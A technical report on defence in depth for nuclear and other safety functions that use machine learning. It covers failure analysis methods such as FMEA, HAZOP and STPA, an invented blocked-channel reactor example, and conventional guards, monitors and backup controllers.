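# Defence in depth when a safety function uses machine learning: architectures, analysis and demonstration

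## Safety functions, layers of protection and machine learning

Defence in depth protects a hazardous plant or vehicle with successive layers, so that if one fails, the next still prevents or limits harm. Nuclear engineering has the most explicit version, and aviation, railways and the chemical industry use similar approaches. For most of the history of defence in depth, engineers specified what every automatic layer had to do and then built a device, circuit or program to do it. With machine learning (ML), an algorithm instead derives a system's behaviour from data. If one layer contains ML, the plant's owner has to show that the protection as a whole still works, but not all of the established methods for showing this apply.

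### The vocabulary of protection

A safety function is an action that must happen to prevent or limit harm, such as shutting down a reactor or removing heat from the fuel afterwards. A demand is an event in which the plant needs the function. For example, if a coolant pump stops, the fuel heats up and the reactor has to shut down.

Protection systems spend nearly all their time waiting for demands, so engineers rate them by their probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that a system fails to act on a randomly chosen demand. For example, a temperature trip shuts a reactor down when the coolant passes a fixed temperature. If its pfd is 0.001, it fails on average once in 1,000 demands. A pfd applies only to a particular mix of demands, since a trip that responds well to pump failures may respond badly to other kinds of demand.

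Redundancy means having more than one copy of the equipment for the same job. Each of the parallel systems that perform the same safety function is called a channel. A reactor might have three identical temperature channels and shut down when any two of them send a shutdown signal. It can then still shut down if one channel fails, and it won't shut down needlessly if one channel reads too high.

However, identical channels share the same weaknesses. If a technician calibrates all three thermometers against the same faulty reference, all three read low and voting does not help. A common cause failure is the failure of two or more layers or channels from one shared cause. The usual defence is diversity, a deliberate difference between layers or channels that makes joint failure less likely. For example, a second set of channels could measure coolant flow instead of temperature, using equipment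 from another manufacturer, and the faulty reference would not affect it.

A safe state is a condition in which the plant can stay without causing harm. A reactor is in a safe state when the control rods are inserted, the chain reaction has stopped and cooling is still running. Cooling must continue because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel long after shutdown. An aircraft in flight cannot reach a safe state as quickly, which is one reason why methods do not transfer freely between industries.

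The owner combines all of this in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The case for the temperature trip would contain calculations of how fast the fuel heats up, test records for the channels and a maintenance plan. In the UK the owner must also show that risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than the benefit is worth. If a cheap flow trip would halve the remaining risk, the owner has to fit it even if the plant already meets its numerical target. The owner would not have to rebuild the core for a slight improvement.

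### The five levels, and why redundancy is something else

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the best-known scheme of defence in depth. Its International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group set out five levels in a 1996 report, INSAG-10, and the agency's design requirements for nuclear power plants, SSR-2/1, use the same five.

| Level | Purpose | Typical means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design, high quality in construction and operation |
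| 2 | Detect failures and control abnormal operation | Control, limitation and protection systems, surveillance |
| 3 | Control the accidents for which designers planned | Engineered safety systems such as emergency cooling, accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Protection of the containment building, accident management |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a release of radioactive material | Emergency response off the site, such as sheltering and evacuation |

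Each level exists because the one before it may fail, and SSR-2/1 requires designers to make the levels as independent as is practicable. Redundancy makes a level more reliable but does not add another. Three identical temperature channels, for example, belong to one level because they do the same job at the same point in an accident. A plant with six copies of its trip and no containment would have a very reliable trip, but no further protection if it failed.

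A layer is one barrier or system credited in the safety case with preventing or limiting harm, and one level can contain several layers. The boundaries between levels are also less clear-cut than the table shows. For example, INSAG-10 lists protection systems among the means of the second level, while many designers place the reactor trip in the third.

### What changes when behaviour comes from data

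Training an ML component usually means giving an algorithm a large set of recorded inputs, each with the correct answer attached, and letting it adjust the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs match those answers. Engineers then test the model on data they kept out of training. Some systems keep learning in service. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) largely sets these aside, because someone would have to show that every change such a system might make to itself is safe. Keeping the component unchanged after training removes this problem but leaves others. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, wrote the study for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's nuclear regulator.

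Engineers can state the right output of a temperature trip for every input: shut down above the limit and do nothing below it. An ML component normally starts from a much looser requirement, such as finding the people in a picture, and nobody can write out the right answer for every possible picture. If somebody could, as Adelard points out, a conventional program would probably do the job. The training data therefore become the detailed specification, and they may differ from what the designers meant. This is a serious problem for safety analysis, because without a full statement of correct behaviour, nobody can list every way in which the component can be wrong.

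Conventional software assurance also depends on tracing. A reviewer can follow a requirement from the system specification through the design and the lines of code to the tests that cover it. When a test fails, an engineer finds the fault and repairs it. A trained model consists of numbers that no engineer chose, and it has no line that corresponds to "shut down when the coolant stops". To repair a fault, developers have to change the data or the algorithm and train again, which alters the behaviour on all inputs, including those that the component handled correctly before. Adelard considers it infeasible to predict the effect of such a change for all but the simplest models.

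This weakens both halves of the UK's usual justification for computer-based safety systems. The first, production excellence, shows that the developers followed good practice at every stage, and much of its value comes from finding and removing faults along the way. The second, independent confidence-building measures, consists of separate checks of the finished system. For a trained model, these are often limited to black-box testing, which examines only inputs and outputs.

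Test results are harder to generalise for an ML model than for a simple trip. Suppose the temperature trip has its limit at 550 °C, does nothing at 540 °C and acts at 560 °C. An engineer can infer what it will do at 600 °C, because a single threshold governs its behaviour. An ML model's output can change abruptly between two nearly identical inputs, so two correct answers don't guarantee a correct answer for an input between them. Adelard's earlier study for the regulator, ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), illustrates this with a drawing of two defects that lie between the test cases, where the tests miss them. Testing every input is infeasible, because 50 sensors with ten possible readings each give 10<sup>50</sup> combinations.

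Rare inputs matter most for a safety function. Adelard expects surprises mainly on inputs that the training data represent poorly, such as those that occur when neighbouring equipment fails. Those are the conditions in which demands on the safety function arise, and a well-run plant has few recordings of them.

The argument is strongest for components that process camera images or video, where the number of possible inputs is enormous. It is weaker for a model that takes a few dozen physically related temperatures and flows, which has far fewer plausible inputs, and for a small decision tree, which an engineer can read branch by branch. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) allows for these differences by treating the difficulty of assurance, for the most critical uses, as dependent on how well people can understand, explain and check the model.

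### Protecting, advising and optimising

The consequences of an error also depend on the component's role. If ML performs a safety function, a missed detection can leave a demand without a response, and the error adds directly to the pfd of that layer. If ML advises an operator, an error leads to harm only if the operator believes wrong advice or waits for advice that never comes. An ML component that only optimises operation, for example by adjusting power for efficiency, plays no part in responding to demands, but its errors can still create them by pushing the plant towards its limits more often.

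Adelard rates the relative risk as low for systems that inform or advise, medium for those with limited control and high for those with full autonomy, but warns that an advisory system could still pose a high risk if it misled operators during critical decisions. Even a system outside the safety functions may put stress on operators and other equipment if it fails often or raises many false alarms, so an owner who claims that an ML component has no effect on safety has to demonstrate it.

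ONR's 2021 study gives examples of increasing autonomy for functions of the highest criticality: an alarm system that detects possible faults in the core and only advises, a control system that needs a person's authorisation for its key decisions, and a fully autonomous protection system.

### Where the question was posed, and what plants use today

That 2021 study called for research into the role of architecture in justifying the safety of ML systems, and named defence in depth and diversity as topics. Adelard repeated the call almost word for word in the 2026 route map. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency runs a project in which regulators and industry examine new technologies together. *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* also lists managing residual risk through defence in depth among the actions that came out of the project.

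The research is still ahead of any application. In April 2024 ONR stated that the UK's civil nuclear sector had not used AI to deliver critical nuclear safety or security functions. The statement is more than two years old and covers one country, but later accounts from elsewhere are consistent with it. IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (September 2025) lists condition monitoring, fault diagnosis and maintenance planning as established uses. *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants* (Håkansson and Blackett, 2025), a review for the Swedish regulator, describes data analysis, risk prediction, anomaly detection and decision support. The OECD project worked on AI for real-time plant monitoring, and its participants wrote a mock safety case for it, according to Nuclear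 News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

American plants have adopted AI fastest, at least in ordinary operation. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes *IEEE Spectrum* as saying that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors have been offered AI integration this year and that most have accepted. The product is a virtual assistant that the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched in August. An opinion piece, Fierce Network's *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, counts four US reactors with AI in live operation, with uses including predictive maintenance, fuel optimisation and core temperature monitoring. Core temperature monitoring comes closest to a safety function, since an operator may act on its output, but on this description the ML is still advisory.

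Engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically, which *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reports as a first in the United States. Controlling power is a separate job from protective shutdown. The Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a five-layer AI system for running reactors from design to decommissioning, which *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) describes as a plan. None of these accounts mentions an ML component that a plant relies on to shut its reactor down.

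### An invented example: the blocked channel

An invented reactor can serve as the missing case. Coolant flows past its fuel through many parallel pipes. If debris blocks one of them, the fuel there overheats while the rest of the core stays normal. An ML function reads many sensors, including those for temperature, flow and neutron level, and shuts the reactor down when their combined pattern indicates a blockage. The reactor also has a conventional temperature trip, with a pfd of 0.001, and an operator who watches the instruments and can shut the reactor down by hand.

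Blockages that need a shutdown arise 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. Unprotected demands, meaning blockages to which no layer responds in time, must stay below 0.00001 a year, or one in 100,000 years. The temperature trip alone does not achieve this:

0.1 demands a year × 0.001 = 0.0001 unprotected demands a year

This is ten times the target. The target is met only if all three layers fail together on fewer than one demand in 10,000, so the ML function and the operator must between them catch more than nine in ten of the blockages that the trip misses. Those blockages may well be the difficult ones, so the reliability of each layer on ordinary blockages is not enough to show that the target is met.

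The example gives no pfd for the ML function, which reflects the state of the field. The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators wrote in a joint paper that no method existed to quantify the probability that an AI component within a system will fail (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024).

All three layers end in the same action, shutting down the reactor. They occupy one level, or two neighbouring levels, of the IAEA's defence in depth, and none of them replaces the containment or the emergency plan. They may also share sensors, wiring and control rods. If the rods jam, it makes no difference which layer gave the order, so the figures above cover only detecting the blockage and ordering the shutdown.

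Adelard has considered a similar arrangement, in which an ML tripping function has a conventional system or an operator as backup. It lists this among the systems whose risk the surrounding plant can acceptably bound, and adds that false alarms would cause outages. An owner would also have to explain why the plant needs ML. According to ONR's 2021 study, the safety case would very likely have to show that the ML component is necessary and that nothing simpler would do the same job, in order to satisfy ALARP. Here the owner would have to argue that the ML function catches blockages that the trip misses, or catches them soon enough to save the fuel.

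The argument for accepting the blocked-channel design then has five premises:

1. Engineers can identify the failures of the ML function: what counts as a missed blockage or a false alarm, and in which conditions each occurs.
2. Other parts of the plant can catch those failures. Some use conventional engineering, such as a guard, which is a fixed limit on what the ML output can do, or a monitor, which judges whether the component, its inputs or its outputs are acceptable and triggers a response if not. Other monitors use ML themselves, and some of the catching falls to human operators.
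3. The owner can show how reliable each layer is, including the ML function, and can keep that claim valid as the plant changes.
4. The layers do not fail together more often than the calculation allows.
5. Taken together, the layers keep unprotected demands below the target.

A safety case has to connect these premises and supply evidence for each. Doing so requires standards, skilled people, test facilities and data. If one premise is weak, the others have to be stronger. For example, if nobody can justify a figure for the ML function, the operator alone has to catch more than nine in ten of the blockages that the temperature trip misses.

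## What counts as a failure of an ML component, and how failures are identified

The first premise of the blocked-channel argument is that engineers can identify the failures of the ML function before the plant relies on it. This is routine for the temperature trip, which can fail to act above its limit, act below it or act too late. Engineers can trace each of these failures to a sensor, a circuit or a setting. With an ML component, they first have to agree on which outputs are wrong.

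### When an output counts as a failure

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says that a system fails when it departs from the behaviour that someone specified or implicitly expected. A fault, such as a design mistake, causes an error, which is an incorrect internal state that may lead to a failure. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows a software vocabulary standard that reverses this order, so that an error, which may be a human action, shows up in the software as a fault. Adelard considers the idea of a fault inside an ML component contestable, because no engineer designed the model's numbers, and uses "error" for any behaviour that does not meet the design intent. Because these uses conflict, a safety case has to define its terms before the analysis starts.

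All of these definitions measure failure against required or expected behaviour, which ML requirements leave vague. Suppose the requirement is to shut the reactor down if a channel is blocked, and debris covers a fifth of one pipe for a minute before washing out. One engineer would call a shutdown sensible caution and another would call it a false alarm. In practice, whoever labelled similar recordings in the training data as "blocked" or "normal" decides this, perhaps without noticing that it is a safety decision. If that person and the safety analyst disagree, the component can match its training data perfectly and still fail to protect the fuel.

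Conversely, Adelard points out that an AI system can behave correctly in a way nobody expected, and that an operator or monitor may then intervene against the correct action. For example, if the ML function orders a shutdown while every instrument on the operator's desk looks normal, it may have caught a blockage very early or raised a false alarm.

The owner can reduce the vagueness by defining failure in terms of the plant's physics. The function has failed if the fuel in any channel reaches its damage temperature before a shutdown order could take effect. It has raised a false alarm if it orders a shutdown when no channel would have come near that temperature. Engineers can apply this definition in a simulation or after an event, when they know the state of every channel. They usually can't apply it while the reactor is running, because the plant would hardly need the ML function if other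 instruments showed every channel's state in time.

### Causes, pathologies and symptoms

Adelard's 2026 study describes ML failures in largely medical terms. A cause is a gap in development or assurance, which may lie in the data, the algorithm or the software. A pathology is the unwanted behaviour that results, and a symptom is an observable sign of that behaviour in the output or the user interface. Pathologies vary with the kind of model. For example, a large language model can invent content. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, does not, but it can be consistently wrong because it relies on the wrong features.

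In the blocked-channel example, the cause might be that every recorded blockage happened at full power. The pathology would be that the model treats a high neutron level as part of the pattern of a blockage. If a channel then blocks at half power, the output stays at "no blockage", as steady as in normal operation, so the failure has no symptom.

Some failures are easy to see, such as an output that leaves its possible range or swings back and forth while the plant is steady. Others have no distinguishable symptoms. Adelard's example is an output that is wrong but highly plausible. Such outputs are especially troublesome in a protection function, because "no blockage" is the right answer nearly all the time. If there is one blockage in ten years, a model that had learned never to report a blockage would appear perfect for ten years on average, and a monitor that responds to symptoms would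 not detect the failure.

Whether a failure is detectable also depends on the rest of the plant and on the time available. The temperature trip would reveal that the model had missed the blockage, but only when the trip activated. Engineers could find the failure earlier by testing the model on simulated blockages at half power, if they thought to test that condition. Adelard's scheme helps to describe a suspected failure, but it is not a procedure for finding one. To find failures, Adelard recommends a structured hazard analysis that interprets the known pathologies in the context of the application.

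### Failure modes and effects analysis

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts work from the bottom up, listing the parts of a system, asking how each can fail, and tracing the causes and the effect on the whole. They score each failure mode for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) gives a medical version in which the occurrence scale runs from under 0.01% to over 5%, and the detection scale runs from a less than one in 10,000 chance of missing the failure to a more than one in five chance.

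The method needs parts with known ways of failing, which the individual numbers inside a trained model do not have. The whole model can instead be treated as a single part. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) does this with a model that estimates how much charge is left in a car battery. If the estimate is too low, the battery may overcharge and overheat. The paper treats the estimator as a sensor and takes its failure modes from the automotive safety standard ISO 26262: out of range, offset from the true value, stuck at a valid value, and oscillating. The design adds a conventional monitor that reads voltage and temperature, but some of the responsibility for each failure mode stays with the ML part. A simple range check, for instance, would not detect a value that is stuck within the valid range.

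Another way to identify failures is to analyse how the model was made. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert et al., 2025) divides ML development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback, and lists potential failures and countermeasures for each. For example, slow data collection can leave a model trained on the wrong season, and a countermeasure is to limit when and where people collect data. Most of the paper's authors work for Torc Robotics, an autonomous vehicle developer. Because this version starts with data requests, a team could carry out every step well but have chosen the wrong problem. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde et al., 2026) adds a "step zero" for defining the problem and analysing hazards of the whole system, and a step for constructing the correct answers used in training. It also rewrites the scoring criteria, because the usual ones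 had proved ambiguous for ML development.

Analysts cannot get the missing numbers from new criteria. They can say that incomplete data make missed blockages more likely, but the occurrence score for a missed blockage would in effect be the pfd of the ML function, which had to be left out of the blocked-channel example. FMEA is therefore more useful here for finding causes and countermeasures than for ranking them.

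### HAZOP and its guidewords

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team applies guidewords such as "no" or "too much" to each flow or signal in a design and asks what could cause each resulting deviation and what would follow. According to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), the method is based on the theory that risk comes from deviations from design or operating intentions. The team therefore needs a stated intention for everything it examines.

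Guideword analysis works reasonably well at the boundary of an ML component. SHARD, a variant for software, uses five guidewords: omission, commission (acting when no action is due), early, late and value. A team can apply all of them to a shutdown order because everyone knows what the order is for. The method works less well inside the model, because nobody intended the intermediate numbers there to have particular values.

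*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) applies the guidewords to the stages where people did have intentions, such as collecting and labelling data. It adds new ones including "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable", which means that people cannot label part of the data. For the blocked channel, "incapable" would prompt the team to ask about old recordings in which nobody knows whether a pipe was partly blocked. Adelard also suggests guidewords for human behaviour, such as operators placing too much trust in the model's output. It lists a broad base of AI pathologies and related guidewords as a subject for research, so teams still have to adapt their own guidewords.

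### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, analysts first define the losses that the owner wants to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each process and what feedback the controllers receive. For every control action, they ask whether a hazard could arise if the action is absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of order, prolonged or cut short. Finally, they look for scenarios in which control would fail in these hazardous ways. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies these steps to software that contains ML.

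The operator's manual shutdown is one control action in the blocked-channel design, and omitting it while a channel is blocked is unsafe. In one scenario, the operator sees a slight rise in temperature, reads "no blockage" on the ML display and waits. The ML function has then failed in its own layer and weakened a second one. An FMEA confined to the ML function could easily omit this.

In *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, a paper for the European Safety and Reliability Conference, Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) used STPA to analyse the moments when control of a nuclear plant passes between an AI system and an operator. They cite a precedent that did not involve AI, at Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, where an incomplete transfer of the control rods from automatic to manual control led to excessive power within about 40 seconds. The unsafe actions they list include a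 request for help that the machine sends too late and a takeover by an operator who does not know the state of the plant. The causes include gaps in training data, noise that the AI processes as information, and too much or too little trust by the operator.

However, the paper assumes that AI is suitable in principle, and its scenarios depend heavily on "fallback triggers", conditions such as an exceeded safety margin that should prompt a change of control. A plausible but wrong output may not produce any trigger. The paper analyses what can go wrong once a person or system has noticed a problem, or should have, but it doesn't explain how a failure without symptoms would be detected.

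In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed a prototype robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. They used SHARD for technical and procedural deviations and STPA for unsafe actions during interaction with users. Many of the hazards came from mistimed or premature actions and from people misreading the state of the system, without any component failing. This is good evidence that a list of component failures is not enough, although both methods explicitly prompt analysts to consider timing and are likely to find such hazards. The team didn't compare the two methods, so we can't tell how many hazards each would have missed alone.

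STPA also takes a lot of expert labour. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a system with only five components and 20 control actions could yield 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. In the applications that *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveyed, the smallest unit of analysis was always a whole component. Analysis at that level can establish that a wrong output is dangerous, but not why the model produces it. The survey proposes an extension, DeepSTPA, that covers each stage of ML development and analyses the model down to its layers, and demonstrates it on systems including automatic emergency braking. *UniSTPA* (2025) likewise criticises analyses of driving systems in which learned modules handle the whole task, because they treat the model as a single black box. Analysing the modules individually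 helps if they have separate jobs, such as detecting objects and planning a path. But a layer of a neural network often has no job that an analyst could name, so analysing layers presents the same difficulty that HAZOP has with intermediate numbers.

### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. The latter come from functional insufficiencies, which are limits in what a system can do or gaps in its specification, and from the triggering conditions that turn them into hazardous behaviour. For example, a camera system may be unable to recognise an obstacle in low sunlight. The ISO 21448 approach suits ML better than a search for faults, because an ML component can work exactly as built and still be dangerous. In the blocked-channel design, the insufficiency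 could be a lack of training data at low power, and the triggering condition could be a blockage during start-up. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the approach to the AI model itself, including its data and training, while ISO 26262 continues to cover the conventional parts around it.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) applies both analyses to a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. The danger is that the perception system wrongly judges a road suitable. Under ISO 26262, the feature received no safety rating, on the grounds that the driver remains responsible. The ISO 21448 analysis identified a hazard that could cause severe injuries. The authors, who work at Qualcomm, assumed that the remaining risk was too high and did not measure it, so the case does not establish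 how often the hazard would occur. It does show that a screening step can remove an ML component from further analysis before anybody has examined its limits. The owner of a nuclear facility could make the same mistake with a component labelled "advisory".

The main weakness of the method is that someone has to find the triggering conditions, though simulation can help. The tool in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) generates layouts for an autonomous navigation system, runs them in a simulator and flags those in which the system crosses a safety boundary. ISO 21448 calls such scenarios unknown and unsafe, and once the tool has found one, engineers can work on it. The tool searches a coarse grid of positions to keep the number of layouts manageable, so it could miss a dangerous layout between two grid points. A simulator also contains only the conditions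 its builders thought to model.

### The blocked channel worked through

The SHARD guidewords and the sensor failure modes from the battery study suggest five failure modes for the invented ML function. The causes in the table are illustrative.

| Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect on the plant | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed blockage | Data: all recorded blockages happened at full power, and this one happens during start-up | Fuel overheats until the temperature trip or the operator acts | Nothing beforehand |
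| Late order | Training: people labelled recordings as "blocked" only from the temperature peak onwards | Shutdown comes after fuel damage has begun | Nothing in service, but tests that time the response would |
| Unneeded order | Data: no recordings of a pump changeover, which resembles a blockage | An outage, and another demand on cooling after shutdown | The shutdown itself, once engineers find no blockage |
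| Frozen at "no blockage" | Sensors: readings stop updating at plausible values | The function misses every later blockage | Time stamps on the readings, or a regular test signal |
| Flickering order | Sensors: noise while the readings lie close to the model's decision boundary | Shutdown logic that needs a steady signal does not respond | The output record, if someone checks it |

Operators in the control room cannot tell a frozen output from a healthy one or from a missed blockage. If engineers replay a recorded blockage into the function every week, they will detect a frozen output within a week. They will not detect the start-up problem this way, because the recording comes from the same full-power blockages on which the model was trained. The failures that leave the plant unprotected against a blockage are mostly those with the fewest symptoms. The unneeded order is the easiest failure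 to notice and the least dangerous.

### Whether the list can be complete

Nobody can show that the table has enough rows, because there is no full statement of correct behaviour to check it against. Adelard adds that the component's capacity to fail in surprising ways undermines confidence in any failure analysis of it. Methods that work from a catalogue have the same problem. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and Roessner, 2024) proposes supporting a safety case by systematically demonstrating that known AI-specific insufficiencies are absent. This is worthwhile, but it covers only the insufficiencies in the catalogue, and Adelard expects new pathologies to emerge as people use the technology more widely.

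By contrast, the older *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) holds that ML has some unique faults, for example in the training set, but no unique failure modes, because a fault can only cause an incorrect output for some input. The two positions are compatible, because the list of wrong outputs can be short even though Adelard is right that nobody can list all the inputs on which the model will be wrong.

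This suggests that analysts can answer the objection by starting from the hazards of the plant and assuming that the component may produce any output it physically can, at any moment. The ML function has one wire to the shutdown system, which either carries an order or does not. Analysts can establish that the order may be missing, unneeded, late or intermittent without understanding the model. Adelard accepts a version of this argument for AI with limited control, where an owner may reach some confidence that the list of failure modes is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby also consider hazard analysis feasible for AI systems with specific functions, because analysts can predict the hazards from the function and its surroundings. They do, however, expect the analysis to need new or revised methods.

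The reply depends on counting every output, including the display that the operator reads. Even then, the owner knows what can go wrong but not when or how often, so analysts assume the ML function may fail at any moment and give it no credit in the calculation. For the blocked channel, the temperature trip and the operator must then meet the target without it. If a false "no blockage" makes the operator less likely to act, the plant may even be worse off than without the ML function. The first premise therefore holds only partly for this design, because engineers can list the wrong outputs and trace their effects but cannot list the conditions that produce them.

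Greater autonomy weakens even this limited form. Suppose an ML controller chooses one of ten power settings every minute. In an hour it can produce 10<sup>60</sup> different sequences, too many for analysts to check individually, and a setting that is safe by itself may be dangerous after certain others. Analysts can still argue for safety if conventional engineering confines the controller to a range in which every sequence is safe. Adelard considers such demonstrations feasible only for simple outputs or physically constrained systems.

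A fully autonomous system plans long sequences of actions across several connected systems. Adelard thinks it unlikely that anyone could identify all of these sequences, let alone decide which are safe, so a monitor could only react once the plant had entered an unsafe state. Adelard expects such systems to remain limited to uses that have no safety significance or where outside constraints limit what they can do, as with a robot in an enclosed space. For general-purpose AI, such as a large language model, Bloomfield and Rushby observe that the analysis would have to cover every function people might ask of the system and every environment in which they might use it.

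## Guards, monitors and safe states built with conventional engineering

Engineers cannot list the conditions in which the blocked-channel function fails, so they have to assume that it may fail at any moment. How much this matters depends on the surrounding plant. If conventional equipment makes a wrong output harmless, most of the proof concerns that equipment, for which established methods exist. Adelard expects the justification of an AI system to rest mainly on the wider system, because it thinks engineers are very unlikely to be able to gain sufficient confidence in the AI component itself.

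The British regulator, ONR, is cautiously moving in the same direction. Its *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports on discussions with nuclear companies about two uses of ML to analyse images, and mentions indications that suitable architectures may make it possible to demonstrate safety adequately in some applications. The report is not a formal regulatory position. Because so little ML is in safety-related use, the case for these architectures in nuclear plants rests far more on engineering analysis than on operating records.

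### Three claims about a failure

Adelard describes three alternative claims an owner can make. The first is that the plant tolerates failure of the ML component, because none of the component's outputs can cause a hazard through the equipment that uses them. The second is that a wrong output could cause a hazard, but other parts of the system, automatic or human, prevent it. The third is that some hazard remains, but the ML component prevents or reduces larger risks, so the overall risk is ALARP. A single system may need all three claims for different hazards.

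The claims require different amounts of knowledge about the ML component. To show that the plant tolerates failure, engineers need only the complete range of outputs. To show that other parts prevent the hazard, they also need to know which outputs are dangerous, how quickly harm would follow and what would detect the problem in time. An owner who justifies the component by the larger risks it avoids has to know how well it performs, which is the hardest thing to establish. For example, a robot that inspects a radioactive cell spares a worker some radiation, but if it gets stuck and someone has to retrieve it, that person may receive more radiation than the worker would have received during the inspection. Where failure or recovery is far more hazardous than the original task, Adelard thinks the confidence required in the AI is probably unattainable.

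### Hard limits on the output

A guard is the simplest way to support a claim of tolerance. Its fixed limit may come from the output format, conventional software that caps a value, or a physical stop that prevents a valve from opening too far.

Engineers have to check combinations of outputs as well as single values. Suppose an ML optimiser can set the invented reactor's power and coolant flow anywhere between 90% and 100%. In steady operation, the coolant heats up on its way through the core in proportion to power divided by flow. If it heats up by 150 °C when both settings are at 100%, the worst combination is full power with 90% flow:

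150 °C × 100 / 90 = 167 °C

The coolant then leaves the core 17 °C hotter, although each setting is within its own limit. If the fuel can withstand this and every change between permitted settings, the optimiser cannot overheat an otherwise healthy core. Engineers can show this without examining the model.

Adelard points out that the same argument would hold for a random number generator. A guard can be enough to show that the risk is tolerable, but the owner still needs evidence that the ML component is useful and preferable to a conventional alternative. A guard also does not help with the blocked-channel function, whose only outputs are "shut down" and "do not shut down". Both are permissible, so no fixed limit would catch a missed blockage. Guards are therefore much better suited to components that control or optimise than to components that have to detect a demand.

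A guard can also be a simple device that overrides the ML component. In *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, Anderson and Dennis (2023) designed one for a hypothetical robot that surveys a pond of spent nuclear fuel. Whiskers surround the robot. When one touches something, it operates a microswitch, which opens a relay and cuts power to the propellers, whatever the navigation software commands. The device is crude, since a robot with more subtle control could steer away, but its failures are easy to analyse. Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that owners could use this method now.

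Even with the whiskers, the ML navigation still needs evidence to support it. If the robot keeps bumping into things, the switches wear out and the operator may ignore or disable them. Anderson and Dennis therefore require a minimal claim about how rarely the robot's own control will trigger the guard. The robot is hypothetical, so there are no measurements of how often it would trigger the guard or how often the whiskers would fail.

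### Monitoring the inputs and the behaviour

Where a fixed limit would be too restrictive, engineers can add a monitor. An environment monitor checks whether the inputs lie within the operating domain. For the blocked-channel function, conventional software could check that every reading is physically possible and has a recent time stamp, and that the reactor power is within the range on which engineers tested the model.

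Such checks are easy for single readings and harder for combinations. For example, 30% power and a coolant temperature of 550 °C may each be within range, but the training data may contain no case with both. Camera images are harder still, because nobody can express "adequate lighting" as a simple limit on each pixel. Learned detectors of unfamiliar inputs are meant for these cases, but they also depend on training data.

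Adelard suggests two conventional ways to avoid the problem. The owner can define a narrower operating domain that simple software can check, in the extreme case allowing only inputs that engineers have already tested. This gives up much of the benefit of ML, which is its ability to handle inputs that nobody has listed. The owner can also change the surroundings, for instance by installing lamps and a light meter so that the camera always has enough light.

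A behaviour monitor checks the outputs, or the state of the plant that results from them, and intervenes before the system leaves an area that engineers have shown to be safe. Adelard defines three areas for this purpose:

- The operational envelope is the set of conditions in which the owner expects the system to work normally.
- The safe region is the set of conditions in which the system remains safe. It comes from the safety requirements and the hazard analysis.
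- The effective region is the set of conditions in which the supplier's specifications and tests indicate that the ML component does its job.

The envelope should lie inside both regions. Suppose an ML controller adjusts the power of the invented reactor to save fuel. The reactor is safe while the coolant leaves the core below 600 °C. The supplier has tested the controller at 60% to 100% power and at 500 to 580 °C. The owner might choose an envelope of 70% to 100% power and 540 to 565 °C. During start-up at 30% power, the reactor is safe, but the controller is outside its effective region, so it should not control the reactor. If the temperature drifts to 570 °C at full power, the reactor has left the envelope but not the other two regions, and the controller may still bring it back without help.

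The boundary of the effective region is less certain than that of the safe region. Engineers can calculate when fuel overheats, but they test the ML component on only a sample of inputs, and it may fail on others well inside the effective region. A monitor that protects the safe region is therefore better justified than one that relies on the supplier's account of where the component works.

### Switching to a simple backup in time

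A system with a monitor also needs a way to respond when the monitor detects a problem. In run-time assurance, a complex controller normally runs the system, and a switching rule transfers control to a simple backup controller when the system approaches danger. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed the best-known version, Simplex. Bloomfield and Rushby note that ASTM F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft, endorses run-time checking by conventionally engineered components.

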